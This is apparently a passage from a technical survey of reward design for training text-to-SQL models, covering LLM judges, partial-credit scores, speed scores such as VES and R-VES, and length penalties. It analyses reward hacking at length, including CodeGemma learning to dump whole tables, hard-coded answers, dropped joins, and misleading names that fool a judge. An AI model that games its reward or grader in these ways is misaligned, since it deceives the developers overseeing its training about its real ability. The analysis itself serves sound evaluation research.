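A model judge can miss most errors even if the ones it reports are usually real. Zhu and colleagues had a reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 check BIRD's training questions, hints and reference queries for mistakes, letting it run up to 30 queries on each item. When it reported an error it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts eventually corrected. A judge like this would rarely penalize a correct query and would let most lucky matches through, though newer models may do better.

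The main objection to judges in training is that they are one more thing to game. Rai and colleagues decided against one for this reason. A program that compares results ignores how a query is worded, but a judge reads the text, and the model under training writes that text. Here is the dropped filter again:

```sql
WITH paid_orders AS (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE year = 2025)
SELECT customer FROM paid_orders
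```

The name `paid_orders` suggests a filter that the query does not contain. A comment such as `-- all orders in this table are paid` might be even more misleading. A scorer can delete comments and replace names with neutral ones before the judge reads the query, but it cannot remove every feature that sways a judge. Weng and colleagues trained a graph-based reward that did not use names or comments, and they still had to correct several kinds of systematic error in it.

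How much a model can gain by fooling the judge depends on which queries the judge can accept. If the judge reviews only queries that already match the reference result, fooling it gets the model no more reward than execution match alone would have given. A judge like FLEX, which can also accept a query whose result differs from the reference, is more useful on a benchmark with many bad references. But in training, it would let a model get full reward for a persuasive query that doesn't return the right result on any database.

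## Partial credit

Under EX, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts are wrong, which happens often on hard questions. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct query. At 1%, the figure is 85%. Partial credit gives wrong attempts different scores, so that training can favor the better ones. However, a model may find a wrong query that reliably earns partial credit and keep producing it instead of learning to write correct ones.

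### Ways to score a wrong query

Bigram overlap is one form of partial credit. Developers also use several forms that don't compare the text of the queries:

- Credit for running: the query earns something if the database can execute it.
- Result overlap: the query earns more the more of the correct answer it returns.
- Cell precision and recall: two measures of overlap that count individual table cells.
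- Column-set matching: the query earns credit for each column that contains the right values.
- Schema credit: the query earns credit for naming the same tables and columns as the reference query.

Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, define the two cell scores as follows:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{returned cells that are in the reference result}}{\text{all returned cells}}$$

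$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference cells that the query returned}}{\text{all cells in the reference result}}$$

A third score is the smaller result's row count divided by the larger's. Without it, `SELECT name` and `SELECT DISTINCT name` would score the same, because both return the same distinct values.

The next table shows these scores for the first shop example, where the user wants the customers with a paid order in 2025 and the correct answer is Ana and Ben. Schema credit here is the share of the reference query's four names (`orders`, `customer`, `year` and `status`) that appear in the generated query.

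| Query | EX | Cell recall | Cell precision | Row ratio | Column sets | Schema credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropped filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Hard-coded answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dump | 0 | 1 | 2/12 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Near-copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The dump, `SELECT * FROM orders`, has perfect recall because both names are among its twelve cells. Its precision is 2/12, or 2/9 if the scorer counts each distinct value once. Its schema credit would rise to 1 if the scorer expanded the asterisk into column names.

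Averaging recall, precision and the row ratio would give the dump 0.61 and the near-copy 0.17, even though the near-copy is one character away from the correct query and the dump has no filter. Overlap scores measure how close the output is to the right answer, which can be a poor guide to how much of the query needs fixing. They also don't help with Nair and colleagues' `'Female'` query, which returns nothing and so has no overlap with the correct answer.

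### CodeGemma's medal tables

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, describe a model that learned to dump. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, on 2,961 questions about athletes and their medals. An all-or-nothing reward seemed too sparse to them, so they added up points for several outcomes:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The query fails to run | −100 |
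| The query runs | 1 |
| The result overlaps with the correct answer | 0 to 100 |
| The result matches the correct answer exactly | 1,000 |

A correct query therefore earns 1,101 points. One question asked for the city where the athlete Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals, which is Kuala Lumpur. CodeGemma joined four tables and used `SELECT *` to return every column of every medal the athlete had won. The result included Kuala Lumpur, and the query earned 101 points.

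CodeGemma got one of the 101 points because the query ran, so the overlap score must have been at its maximum of 100. That score cannot have penalized the extra rows and columns, and therefore worked like recall without precision. CodeGemma could also earn 101 points on other questions by changing only the athlete's name, and according to Kulkarni and Srikumar, training kept reinforcing this trick.

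SQLCoder trained on the same reward and did not develop this behavior. Its share of exact matches on the test questions rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while CodeGemma's barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.7%. However, the share of CodeGemma's queries that failed to run fell from 11.1% to 4.5%.

The test results don't support blaming the dumps for CodeGemma's lack of progress. A dump gets full overlap and no exact match, so a model that often dumped would have an overlap score well above its exact match score. CodeGemma's overlap score was 0.7 points above its exact match score both before and after training. However, Kulkarni and Srikumar tested the version that had done best on a separate set of questions, which may have favored one that rarely dumped. They give one example of a dump and no count, so it is unclear how common dumps were at their peak. They also didn't train CodeGemma without the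 overlap points, which would have been the best test of their explanation.

### When dumping pays

Suppose an honest attempt at a question is exactly right with probability *p*, and otherwise runs but has no overlap with the answer. Its expected reward is

$$1101p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 1100p$$

A dump that contains the answer always earns 101. It therefore pays better than trying if

$$1 + 1100p < 101, \quad \text{so} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

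CodeGemma answered about half of the test questions correctly, which is far above this threshold. But *p* differs from question to question, and a model that averages 50% can still fail many questions almost every time.

The 9.1% threshold depends on several simplifications. Honest attempts sometimes fail to run, and if every wrong attempt failed and lost 100 points, the threshold would rise to 16.7%. Honest attempts can also be partly right, and if wrong ones earned 50 overlap points on average, the threshold would fall to 4.8%. A dump also doesn't always contain the answer. For example, the number of medals an athlete won is a count, which is unlikely to appear in any cell of the medal table.

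The largest simplification is assuming that the model maximizes its average points. Kulkarni and Srikumar used GRPO with groups of two, where the better rollout gets the same advantage whether it scores 100 points higher or 1,000. A dump beats any honest attempt that fails, so training would favor dumping on any question where *p* is below 50%. The 1,000-point bonus probably protected against dumping much less than it seems to.

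The same calculation works for other rewards. If a safe but wrong query earns *d*, a failed honest attempt earns *f* and a correct query earns *F*, then the safe query has the higher average reward when

$$p < \frac{d - f}{F - f}$$

The shop dump gets 0.61 when the cell scores are averaged. If a failed attempt gets 0, dumping has a higher expected score than trying to answer when the model's chance of success is below 61%. Including precision helped little because the developer averaged it with recall, so a dump with perfect recall would never score below 1/3, however large the table. Multiplying precision by recall works better. The shop dump would then get 0.17, and a dump of a table with thousands of rows would get almost 0.

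### SQL-ASTRA's column sets

*SQL-ASTRA* (2026) uses a form of partial credit on which dumps do badly. It works as follows:

1. If the two results contain the same rows, ignoring repeats, the query earns 1.
2. Otherwise, the scorer lists the distinct values in each column of both results.
3. It counts the reference columns whose set of values also appears as a column in the generated result. Call this number *M*.
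4. The query earns

$$0.8 \cdot \frac{M^2}{C^* \, C}$$

where *C\** and *C* are the numbers of columns in the reference result and the generated result.

The shop dump earns 0 because its customer column also contains Cal. If it returned only the two correct rows but all four columns, it would earn 0.8 × 1/4, or 0.2.

This scorer doesn't check which values belong in the same row. Suppose the correct answer is that Ana paid 30 and Ben paid 50. A result in which Ana paid 50 and Ben paid 30 still matches on both columns, because each column contains the right values. *SQL-ASTRA* includes the factor of 0.8 to address this problem. Scrambled rows can earn at most 0.8, while a correct result earns 1.

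A model doesn't need an elaborate trick to scramble rows. It can simply leave out a join condition:

```sql
SELECT c.name, p.amount FROM customers AS c, payments AS p
```

This pairs every customer with every payment. As long as each customer has paid something, both columns contain exactly the right values, and the query earns 0.8. By the formula above, if failed attempts earn nothing, leaving out the condition earns more on average unless the model gets the join right at least 80% of the time. *SQL-ASTRA* reports that changing the 0.8 made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that scrambled results were rare in its training runs.

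Columns with few distinct values are also easy to match. If the user asks who ordered in 2025 and whether each order was paid, the second column of the shop's reference result contains only the word "paid". The query `SELECT 'paid'` matches one of the two reference columns and earns 0.4, even though it returns no customers.

In *SQL-ASTRA*, the model can run several queries before it finishes, each of which gets a column-set score. Rewarding every improvement would let a model gain points by making its query worse and then repairing it. The system therefore gives one reward for the whole sequence, in which a fall counts 1.5 times as much as a rise of the same size. Going from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 and going back subtracts 0.9, so a round trip loses 0.3. In an experiment where falls and rises counted equally, the model repeated itself in needless loops, and its accuracy on BIRD was 60.1% instead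 of 64.2%.

In the paper's worked examples, the sequence reward gives 1.00 to a model that gets the query right at once and stops, 0.90 for a wrong query followed by a right one, and only 0.70 for two right queries in a row. A model that takes two turns therefore earns more if its first query is wrong. This could discourage a model from double-checking a correct answer, though the paper's accuracy figures don't show whether it did.

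### Credit for the right tables and columns

Schema credit ignores the result, so neither a dump nor a scrambled join can exploit it through the output. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, use this version:

$$R_{\text{entity}} = \frac{\text{tables and columns that both queries use}}{\text{tables and columns that the reference query uses}}$$

This score is also recall, so extra names don't lower it, and a query that mentions every table and column in the database scores 1. A query can include extra names without changing its result by putting them in a subquery it never uses. According to *Progress-SQL*, Pourreza and colleagues instead divide the number of shared names by the number that appear in either query, so a query with the four right names and four unnecessary ones scores 0.5.

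Padding a query can add only a little to the reward in *ReEx-SQL*, because the entity score is worth at most 1 point out of 12, while returning the right result adds 3. The accuracy figures show no sign of padding, and the entity score seems to help. In a test with slightly different weights, removing it lowered accuracy on BIRD from 60.9% to 57.8%.

A more common problem may be that schema credit penalizes correct queries. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 19.1% and 42.3% of the answers that returned the right result on BIRD, depending on the difficulty of the question, used different columns from the reference query. One question asks which molecule a certain chemical bond belongs to. The reference query joins a table of atoms to a table of connections, but the database also has a table of bonds that lists the molecule directly. A query on that table is simpler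 and returns the same answer, but it uses neither of the reference query's tables.

### Does partial credit train better models?

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue for rewarding correct results and little else. Their reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result matches the reference} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the result is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

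They tried more finely graded rewards and saw no significant improvement. They also say those rewards made models "lazy", meaning that the models favored easy short-term reward over correct answers, but they give no figures or examples. Their main evidence is how well the simple reward worked. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 71.8% on BIRD's test set, the highest score for a single model at the time. Dave and colleagues report that Databricks later reached 73.6% with another simple reward, using a model of the same size and no training data beyond BIRD's.

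These results show that a strong model can do well without much partial credit. They don't show that more partial credit would have made it worse, because neither figure comes from a comparison of rewards. Yao and colleagues also changed several other things. For instance, they got 64.9% on BIRD's development set when they started from a general coding model, and 70.5% when they used a starting model already trained for SQL, a different training schedule and a better prompt.

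Their reward also gives some partial credit, since `SELECT 1` receives 0.1. This is a minor flaw, because a genuine attempt to answer the question receives the same 0.1 as long as it runs. `SELECT 1` has a higher expected reward only on questions where the model is almost always wrong and its queries often fail to run.

The most systematic comparison is in the 2026 version of *Think2SQL*. Papicchio and colleagues trained models of three sizes with three rewards. The first is a version of EX that counts repeated rows, plus a little credit for correct formatting. The second replaces EX with a score based on cell precision, cell recall and the row ratio. The third uses the same score but gives 0 to queries that fail to run and at least 0.1 to properly formatted queries that run. They also varied how training turns rewards into advantages. The table shows accuracy on BIRD's development set, where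 "group" means GRPO's usual method and "batch" means adjusting rewards across all the questions in a training batch.

| Model size | Before training | Scaling | EX | Cell scores | Cell scores with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 49.0 | group | 54.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| 4 billion | 49.0 | batch | 58.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| 8 billion | 52.0 | group | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| 8 billion | 52.0 | batch | 58.8 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
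| 14 billion | 55.2 | group | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 55.2 | batch | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 |

Partial credit shows its clearest gain in the first row, where it raises the smallest model's accuracy from 54.5% to 59.6%. But switching EX to batch scaling achieves most of that gain without any partial credit for the result. If each type of reward uses its better scaling, partial credit is ahead by 1.4 points for the smallest model, behind by 1.0 for the middle one and level for the largest. This comparison slightly favors partial credit, because there were two versions of it to choose from and only one of EX. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could easily be noise.

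Papicchio and colleagues suspect that the minimum of 0.1 encouraged reward hacking in the largest model, because accuracy was 2.5 points lower with it than with the plain cell scores. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin, since the difference was only 0.5 points with batch scaling and they don't describe any query that exploited the minimum.

They also trained the smallest model with the reward from *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*. It averaged 67.7% over six test sets, compared with 64.5% for EX and 68.7% for the cell scores with a minimum. Giving partial credit only for queries that run therefore achieved about three-quarters of the cell scores' improvement over EX. On BIRD, where the model reached 56.3%, it achieved only about a third.

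So the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The reward that Yao and colleagues recommend already includes the form of partial credit that is easiest to compute, and their best models started from one already trained heavily on SQL. Such a model seldom gets every attempt in a group wrong, so credit for wrong answers is less necessary.

*SQL-ASTRA* gives some further support to partial credit for small models. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, its designers compared column-set matching with a reward of 0 or 1 in three setups:

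| Setup | Reward of 0 or 1 | Column-set matching |
|---|---|---|
| One query per question | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Several turns | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Several turns, one reward for the sequence | 63.6 | 64.2 |

The gains were small but all in the same direction. Letting the model take several turns made a bigger difference than the choice of reward.

### ACE-SQL's case against dense rewards

*ACE-SQL* seems to point the other way. In this system, one 8-billion-parameter model does two jobs. It first picks the columns that it expects to need, then writes a query using only those columns. Chen and colleagues compared two rewards for the first job. The sparse reward pays only if the model picks exactly the set of columns that its successful queries have used most often. The dense reward gives partial credit for a selection *C*:

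$$R(C) = \max_{S} \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{|C \setminus U|}{|C|}$$

Here *S* is the set of columns that some successful query used, and *U* is the union of all such sets. The first part measures how much of a successful set the model picked. The second deducts points for columns that no successful query has used.

| Reward for picking columns | Quality of the columns | Accuracy of the whole system |
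|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Dense | 62.3 | 62.1 |
| Sparse | 64.2 | 65.3 |

The quality of the columns was measured by how often a separate model wrote a correct query when given them. The sparse reward raised this rate by 2.7 points and the dense one by 0.8. But the dense reward made the whole system 1.5 points worse than before this training.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model made selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete, which they call reward hacking. The formula makes this plausible, since a selection with one of two necessary columns earns 0.5. The formula can also reward selecting too many columns. Suppose one successful query used `customer` and `year`, and another used `customer` and `status`. Selecting all three columns earns full marks, although no successful query needed all three. If a database offers many ways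 to answer a question, the model could select a long list of columns without lowering its score.

Their second explanation, which doesn't involve shortcuts, is that learning to pick columns may have interfered with learning to write queries. Both jobs train the same model, and the dense reward produced updates for picking columns that were about twice as large as those for writing queries. This could explain why the whole system got worse even though its column choices got slightly better.

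Whichever explanation is right, the result doesn't contradict *Think2SQL*. Both *ACE-SQL* runs used a reward with no partial credit for writing the query, so they didn't test partial credit for a query's result. Chen and colleagues had also chosen their training questions to suit a sparse reward. They kept only those that the starting model answered correctly in 2 to 14 of 16 attempts, which left few questions on which every attempt would fail. Choosing questions by difficulty addresses the problem that partial credit is meant to solve without rewarding wrong queries, but the model doesn't train on the hardest questions.

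*TRUST-SQL* (2026) reports a similar result with graded credit for picking tables and columns. A selection earned credit only if it included everything the reference query used, and it earned less the more unnecessary columns it had. The credit also counted only if the final query was correct. Training with it settled at what the paper calls a "suboptimal 64.0%". The paper's explanation is that the model was pulled between including every necessary column and leaving columns out.

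### How much wrong queries earn

Partial credit also raises the reward for subtly wrong queries, including ones that EX would catch. When Rai and colleagues applied partial-credit rewards to the buggy queries from their audit, the average reward was 0.65 to 0.66, compared with 0.30 for an exact match on one database. Queries that match by luck score 1 either way, so the other 70% or so, which EX would score 0, must have averaged about 0.5 with partial credit.

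Half marks are defensible for a query with one mistake, and they give the model something to learn from when none of its attempts are correct. But they also weaken the incentive to attempt the difficult part of a question. Suppose a query that ignores refunds reliably earns 0.5, while a query that tries to include them earns 1 if the join is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ignoring refunds then has the higher average reward until the model gets the join right more than half the time. Rai and colleagues saw that partial credit gave more training signal, but they did not train a model with it, so they could not see whether a model would get stuck avoiding the difficult part.

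## Rewards for fast or short queries

Two queries can return the same rows at very different cost. Suppose the shop also keeps a table of customers, and a model answers "Who ordered in 2025?" with a join it doesn't need:

```sql
SELECT o.customer FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.name = o.customer
WHERE o.year = 2025
```

If every order belongs to exactly one listed customer, the join doesn't change the result, but the database may still have to look up a customer for each order. This query scores 1 on EX, the same as the version without the join, so training on EX doesn't reward a model for leaving the join out.

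Benchmark designers have added scores for speed, and some developers reward speed or brevity in training. EX gives the same score to a correct query and to one that returns the right result by luck. Adding a speed score often favors the lucky query, because a query that skips part of the work tends to finish sooner.

### VES and R-VES

BIRD's original efficiency score was the Valid Efficiency Score, or VES. For *N* questions, it is

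$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \sqrt{\frac{T_i^*}{T_i}}$$

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the generated query returns the reference result and 0 otherwise, *T*\*<sub>i</sub> is the reference query's running time, and *T*<sub>i</sub> is the generated query's. A system that answers every question correctly at the reference's speed scores 100. A correct query that runs four times as fast as the reference counts double.

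The BIRD team stopped using VES for new submissions on August 4, 2024, because the time ratio has no upper limit. A few extremely fast queries could produce a high score even if most of a system's queries were slow. For example, if nine correct queries run at half the reference's speed and the tenth runs 100 times as fast, VES is 164.

The replacement, the Reward-based Valid Efficiency Score (R-VES), which BIRD introduced with a small development set of 500 questions, uses five steps instead of a ratio. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Agentar-Scale-SQL*, print a different formula under the same name. It gives 1 to any matching query that is faster than the reference, and otherwise

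$$\frac{2}{1 + T/T^*}$$

| Generated query's speed | VES | R-VES | Capped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least twice the reference's | 1.41 or more | 1.25 | 1 |
| From equal to twice | 1 to 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| From half to equal | 0.71 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 to 1 |
| From a quarter to half | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Below a quarter | under 0.50 | 0.25 | under 0.40 |
| Any speed, wrong result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

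The ten queries in the example would score 80 under R-VES and 70 under the capped version.

The capped version's formula, as printed, also averages over matching queries only, so a system could raise its score by getting slow questions wrong. The published scores, however, seem to count wrong answers as 0. On BIRD's test set, the Agentar system's R-VES falls from 81.90 on simple questions to 68.03 on challenging ones, closely following its execution accuracy, which falls from 86.83% to 71.23%.

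### When the faster wrong query pays more

Suppose a user wants the customers who paid for an order in 2025, and the shop records payments in a separate table. The first query below is correct, and the second is a shortcut:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT o.customer FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.year = 2025

SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
```

The shortcut leaves out the join and the `DISTINCT`. If every customer who ordered in 2025 also paid, it returns the same names with repeats, which BIRD's comparator ignores. Under EX, the shortcut scores the same as the correct query when their results match and lower when they don't. A speed score can give the shortcut a higher average reward. If the correct query scores *c*, and the shortcut scores *s* when it matches and 0 otherwise, this happens when the shortcut's chance of matching is above *c*/*s*.

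Suppose the shortcut runs four times as fast as the correct query. The table shows how likely the shortcut's result must be to match before it earns a higher reward on average.

| Correct query's running time | VES | R-VES | Capped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference's | 50% | never | never |
| Same as the reference's | 50% | 80% | never |
| Twice the reference's | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Four times the reference's | 50% | 50% | 40% |

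Under VES, only the relative speed of the two queries matters, so the threshold is always 50%. R-VES lowers the bonus for a fast query, which raises the threshold to 80% when the correct query runs at the reference's speed. (Taking the square root of each step, as VES does with its ratio, would raise it to 89%.) The cap at 1 removes the bonus but keeps the penalty for slowness, so a model that writes correct but slow queries can still gain by taking the shortcut. In the last row, the capped version has the lowest threshold of the three.

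Few users would trade correctness for speed. Wang and colleagues, who build commercial data assistants, report that their business customers often tolerate a delay of several seconds on a complex question but find a wrong query unacceptable.

Some common mistakes still match the reference result often enough that a faster query containing them can outscore a correct one on average. In Rai and colleagues' synthetic shops, queries that ignored refunds or invoice corrections matched 55% to 69% of the time. If either mistake made a query four times as fast as the reference, that query would on average outscore a correct query running at the reference's speed under VES, but not under R-VES.

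Only some mistakes make a query faster. Dropping a join or a `DISTINCT` usually saves time, because the database no longer has to match rows or look for duplicates. Dropping a simple filter may save almost no time, and can even slow the query down if the filter let the database use an index (a lookup structure that finds matching rows without reading the whole table).

#### What GRPO does to the thresholds

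R-VES limits the incentive to take shortcuts by keeping the speed bonus small, but GRPO largely undoes this protection. Suppose each group has eight rollouts, of which six are correct and run at the reference query's speed, and two use a shortcut that runs four times as fast. The shortcut's result on the benchmark database may or may not match the reference's, depending on the question.

| | Shortcut's advantage under EX | Under R-VES | Under VES |
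|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the shortcut matches | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Questions where it fails | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

VES gives the matching shortcut a reward of 2 and R-VES gives it 1.25, but the advantage is the same because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The threshold in groups like these is therefore 50% under both scores. EX discourages the shortcut when it fails and is neutral when it matches, so on average it always discourages the shortcut. The capped version does the same here because the correct query already gets the maximum reward.

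As with ReViSQL's penalty of 0.2, the size of the bonus matters more if the group also contains other failed attempts.

#### Answers that read no table

A hard-coded answer is almost the fastest query possible. If the reference takes one second and `SELECT 10` takes a tenth of a millisecond, the time ratio is 10,000 and the query counts 100 times as much as a correct query that runs as fast as the reference. A system could fail 99 questions out of 100, hard-code the last one and still get a VES of 100, while its R-VES would be 1.25.

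The incentive also affects models that can write the correct query. Such a model could run that query first, then submit a second query that returns the result as a constant. If the scorer times only the final query, the time spent on the first doesn't lower the score. EX gives both queries the same score, while VES and R-VES give the constant a higher one.

The obvious fix is to reward speed only if the query's results also match on hidden copies of the database. These copies are good at catching hard-coded answers but would help less with the shortcut that skips the payments table. That shortcut would fail only if a copy included a customer with an unpaid order and no paid ones.

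### Problems with timing

A query on a fixed database mostly returns the same result each time, but its running time varies with what else the machine is doing and whether the data is already in memory. Suppose a query takes 200 milliseconds when the database has to read from disk and 50 milliseconds when it doesn't. If the scorer runs the reference first and then an identical generated query, the generated one seems four times as fast and gets a VES of 2.

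In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) took care to avoid this by running each BIRD query 100 times, alternating it with the reference on the same machine, and discarding times more than three standard deviations from the mean. Their system, HERO, repeatedly edits the instructions given to GPT-5 and keeps edits that improve accuracy. They compared it with other ways of improving the instructions, including GEPA. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

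| Instructions | Accuracy on BIRD | VES | VES divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 (0.3) | 79.1 (5.0) | 1.33 |
| GEPA | 62.6 (0.6) | 73.1 (3.6) | 1.17 |
| HERO | 63.6 (0.2) | 91.9 (6.4) | 1.45 |

GEPA and HERO differ by one point in accuracy and by 19 in VES. Lu and colleagues fairly conclude that HERO improved accuracy without making its queries slower, but it is less clear that the queries became faster. If correct queries had kept their original average of 1.33, the higher accuracy alone would have raised VES to 84.6. The remaining 7.3 points are close to the variation between runs. That variation comes from differences in the queries as well as timing noise, though accuracy hardly changed between runs.

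On a benchmark for Cypher, a query language for graph databases, one method averaged a VES of 137.7 with a standard deviation of 50.8, while its accuracy varied by only 1.3 points. A few very fast queries could cause that much variation in VES.

**Slow reference queries.** The table's last column is above 1 even for the original instructions, which didn't mention speed. Annotators write reference queries to be correct, and if a reference query includes a redundant join, any correct query without it earns a bonus. Part of VES therefore reflects how slow the annotators' queries are. BIRD lists a VES of 90.27 for its human experts, who answer 92.96% of the test questions correctly. HERO scored higher on VES while answering 63.6% correctly. The two results come from different questions and machines, but they show that an uncapped speed score is a poor measure of correctness.

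**Steps and repeated timing.** R-VES assigns rewards in steps, which limits the effect of extreme times but makes the score sensitive to timing noise near a step. A generated query identical to the reference has a true time ratio of exactly 1, where the reward jumps from 0.75 to 1, so tiny timing differences decide which reward it gets. According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators repeat the measurement several times and report the highest score. If they timed each query five times and kept its best score, an identical query would get full credit 97% of the time instead of 50%. If they instead chose the best of five complete runs, independent errors would mostly cancel out over BIRD's 1,789 test questions, and the gain would be about 0.3 points, compared with a gap of 0.76 points between the top two systems in Wang and colleagues' table.

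Timing noise matters more in training, where it can become the whole reward signal. If all the rollouts in a group contain the same correct query, EX gives each an advantage of 0. A continuous score such as VES gives them slightly different rewards, and GRPO scales those differences up to full-sized advantages. Training then reinforces whatever wording happened to accompany the shortest measured time.

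### Penalties for long outputs

Developers penalize length because long outputs take more time and computing power to generate. A penalty on the length of the SQL itself has much the same flaw as a speed score. The shop's original reference query has twelve space-separated pieces. Dropping the filter on `status` cuts that to eight, and `SELECT 10` has only two.

A more common target is the whole output, including the model's reasoning. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen and colleagues use this penalty for an output of *L* tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

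$$P(L) = 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{L - 512}{1536},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. Outputs of up to 512 tokens lose nothing, an output of 1,280 tokens loses 0.25, and one of 2,048 tokens, the maximum, loses 0.5.

The penalty's effect depends on which outputs it applies to. If a developer subtracted it from EX whether or not the answer was correct, a short wrong answer would earn 0 and a long wrong answer −0.5. On a question where every rollout fails, GRPO would reinforce the shortest failure. A long attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.2 on average, less than the 0 earned by giving up immediately. Long reasoning would increase the average reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

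Chen and colleagues prevent this by applying the penalty only to successful outputs:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - P(L) & \text{if the result matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

According to the paper, this prevents reward hacking through short but incorrect responses. The long attempt now earns 0.15 on average, and giving up earns 0. If every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so length has no effect.

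The gate doesn't remove the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Suppose a model matches the reference 40% of the time with a short answer and 70% of the time with 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The average reward is 0.40 for the short answer and 0.35 for the long one, so the model gets a higher reward for the less accurate approach. A short answer that matches by chance also gets a higher reward than a correct query that took longer reasoning.

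The penalty did no visible harm. Reinforcement learning cut the average combined output for choosing columns and writing the query from 1,900 tokens to 930, while accuracy on BIRD rose by 1.7 points. Chen and colleagues credit the gated penalty for the shorter outputs, but they didn't train a version without the penalty or with an ungated one, so the argument for the gate depends on the arithmetic.

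### Systems that rewrite queries for speed

Query rewriting is a related task in which the model takes a correct query and writes a faster one that returns the same result. Two recent systems train language models to do this with GRPO, and both try to prioritize equivalence over speed.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *E3-Rewrite*, split training into two stages. In the first, the model earns points only for queries that run and are equivalent to the original. Once it does this consistently, they add a reward for speed:

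$$R = w_1 E + w_2 V + w_3 \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{K'}{K}\right)$$

Here *E* is 1 if the rewrite is equivalent to the original and 0 otherwise, *V* is 1 if the rewrite can run and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is a weight. *K* and *K′* are the database's estimated costs for the original and the rewrite before running them. Using estimated cost avoids timing noise, but a model could learn to write queries whose cost the database underestimates.

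The equivalence check is stricter than execution match. A formal prover examines the two queries first. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, a language model judges them, and if that is also inconclusive, the system compares the queries' results on sampled databases.

The formula gives the speed reward even to a query that isn't equivalent to the original. With every weight set to 1, `SELECT 1` would earn almost 2 points, one for running and nearly one from the speed reward. Returning the original query unchanged would earn exactly 2. Training on correctness first makes the model unlikely to start the second stage with an answer like `SELECT 1`, but that stage would still reward it.

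Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, use measured running times and give every failure a negative score:

$$R = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the output contains no query} \\ -2.5 & \text{if the query fails to run} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it is not equivalent} \\ \tanh(\ln x) & \text{if it is equivalent but no faster} \\ 3\tanh(\ln x) & \text{if it is equivalent and faster} \end{cases}$$

where *x* is the original's running time divided by the rewrite's. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. An equivalent rewrite therefore always scores above −1, however slow it is, and a non-equivalent one never scores above −1.5.

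Even with this ordering, a risky rewrite can have a higher average reward than a safe choice. A rewrite that is four times as fast gets 2.65 if it passes the equivalence check, while returning the original unchanged gets 0. The risky rewrite has the higher average reward if its chance of passing is above 36%. Without the factor of 3 for faster queries, the threshold would be 63%. A safe rewrite that doubles the speed gets 1.8, and the risky one needs about an 80% chance of passing to match it on average.

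Li and colleagues also noticed that GRPO gives a slow rewrite a high advantage if the rest of its group fails. To fix this, they mix the usual advantage with one that compares the reward with a fixed baseline, then subtract the group's average. In the formula as printed, subtracting the average cancels the baseline, so the slow rewrite still gets a positive advantage. The change does preserve some information about the size of reward differences, so a tiny gain in speed no longer counts as much as a big one.

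Training with a speed reward didn't lower the measured equivalence rate of E3-Rewrite or LASER. Reinforcement learning raised E3-Rewrite's equivalence rate on TPC-H, a standard database speed benchmark, from 90.1% to 99.6%, and reduced the average running time from 32.3 to 29.7 seconds. LASER's 14-billion-parameter model produced equivalent rewrites 75% to 100% of the time on five sets of queries, compared with 46% to 90% for the same model before training.

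But both teams measured these rates by running the original and the rewrite on one database and comparing the results. A fast rewrite that drops a filter would count as equivalent if the filter removed no rows from that database's results. This is a bigger concern for LASER, because E3-Rewrite's prover could reject some of those rewrites during training. Li and colleagues also criticize E3-Rewrite for building its training queries from the templates of the benchmarks used to test it, which could make its rates higher than they would be on unfamiliar queries.

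### Observed gaming

None of these papers reports a text-to-SQL model that learned to drop a join or hard-code an answer because a reward favored speed. The systems with the best-documented speed scores weren't rewarded for speed during training. Agentar had the highest R-VES on BIRD's leaderboard in November 2025, but Wang and colleagues trained its query generator with *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*'s simple reward, which ignores running time.

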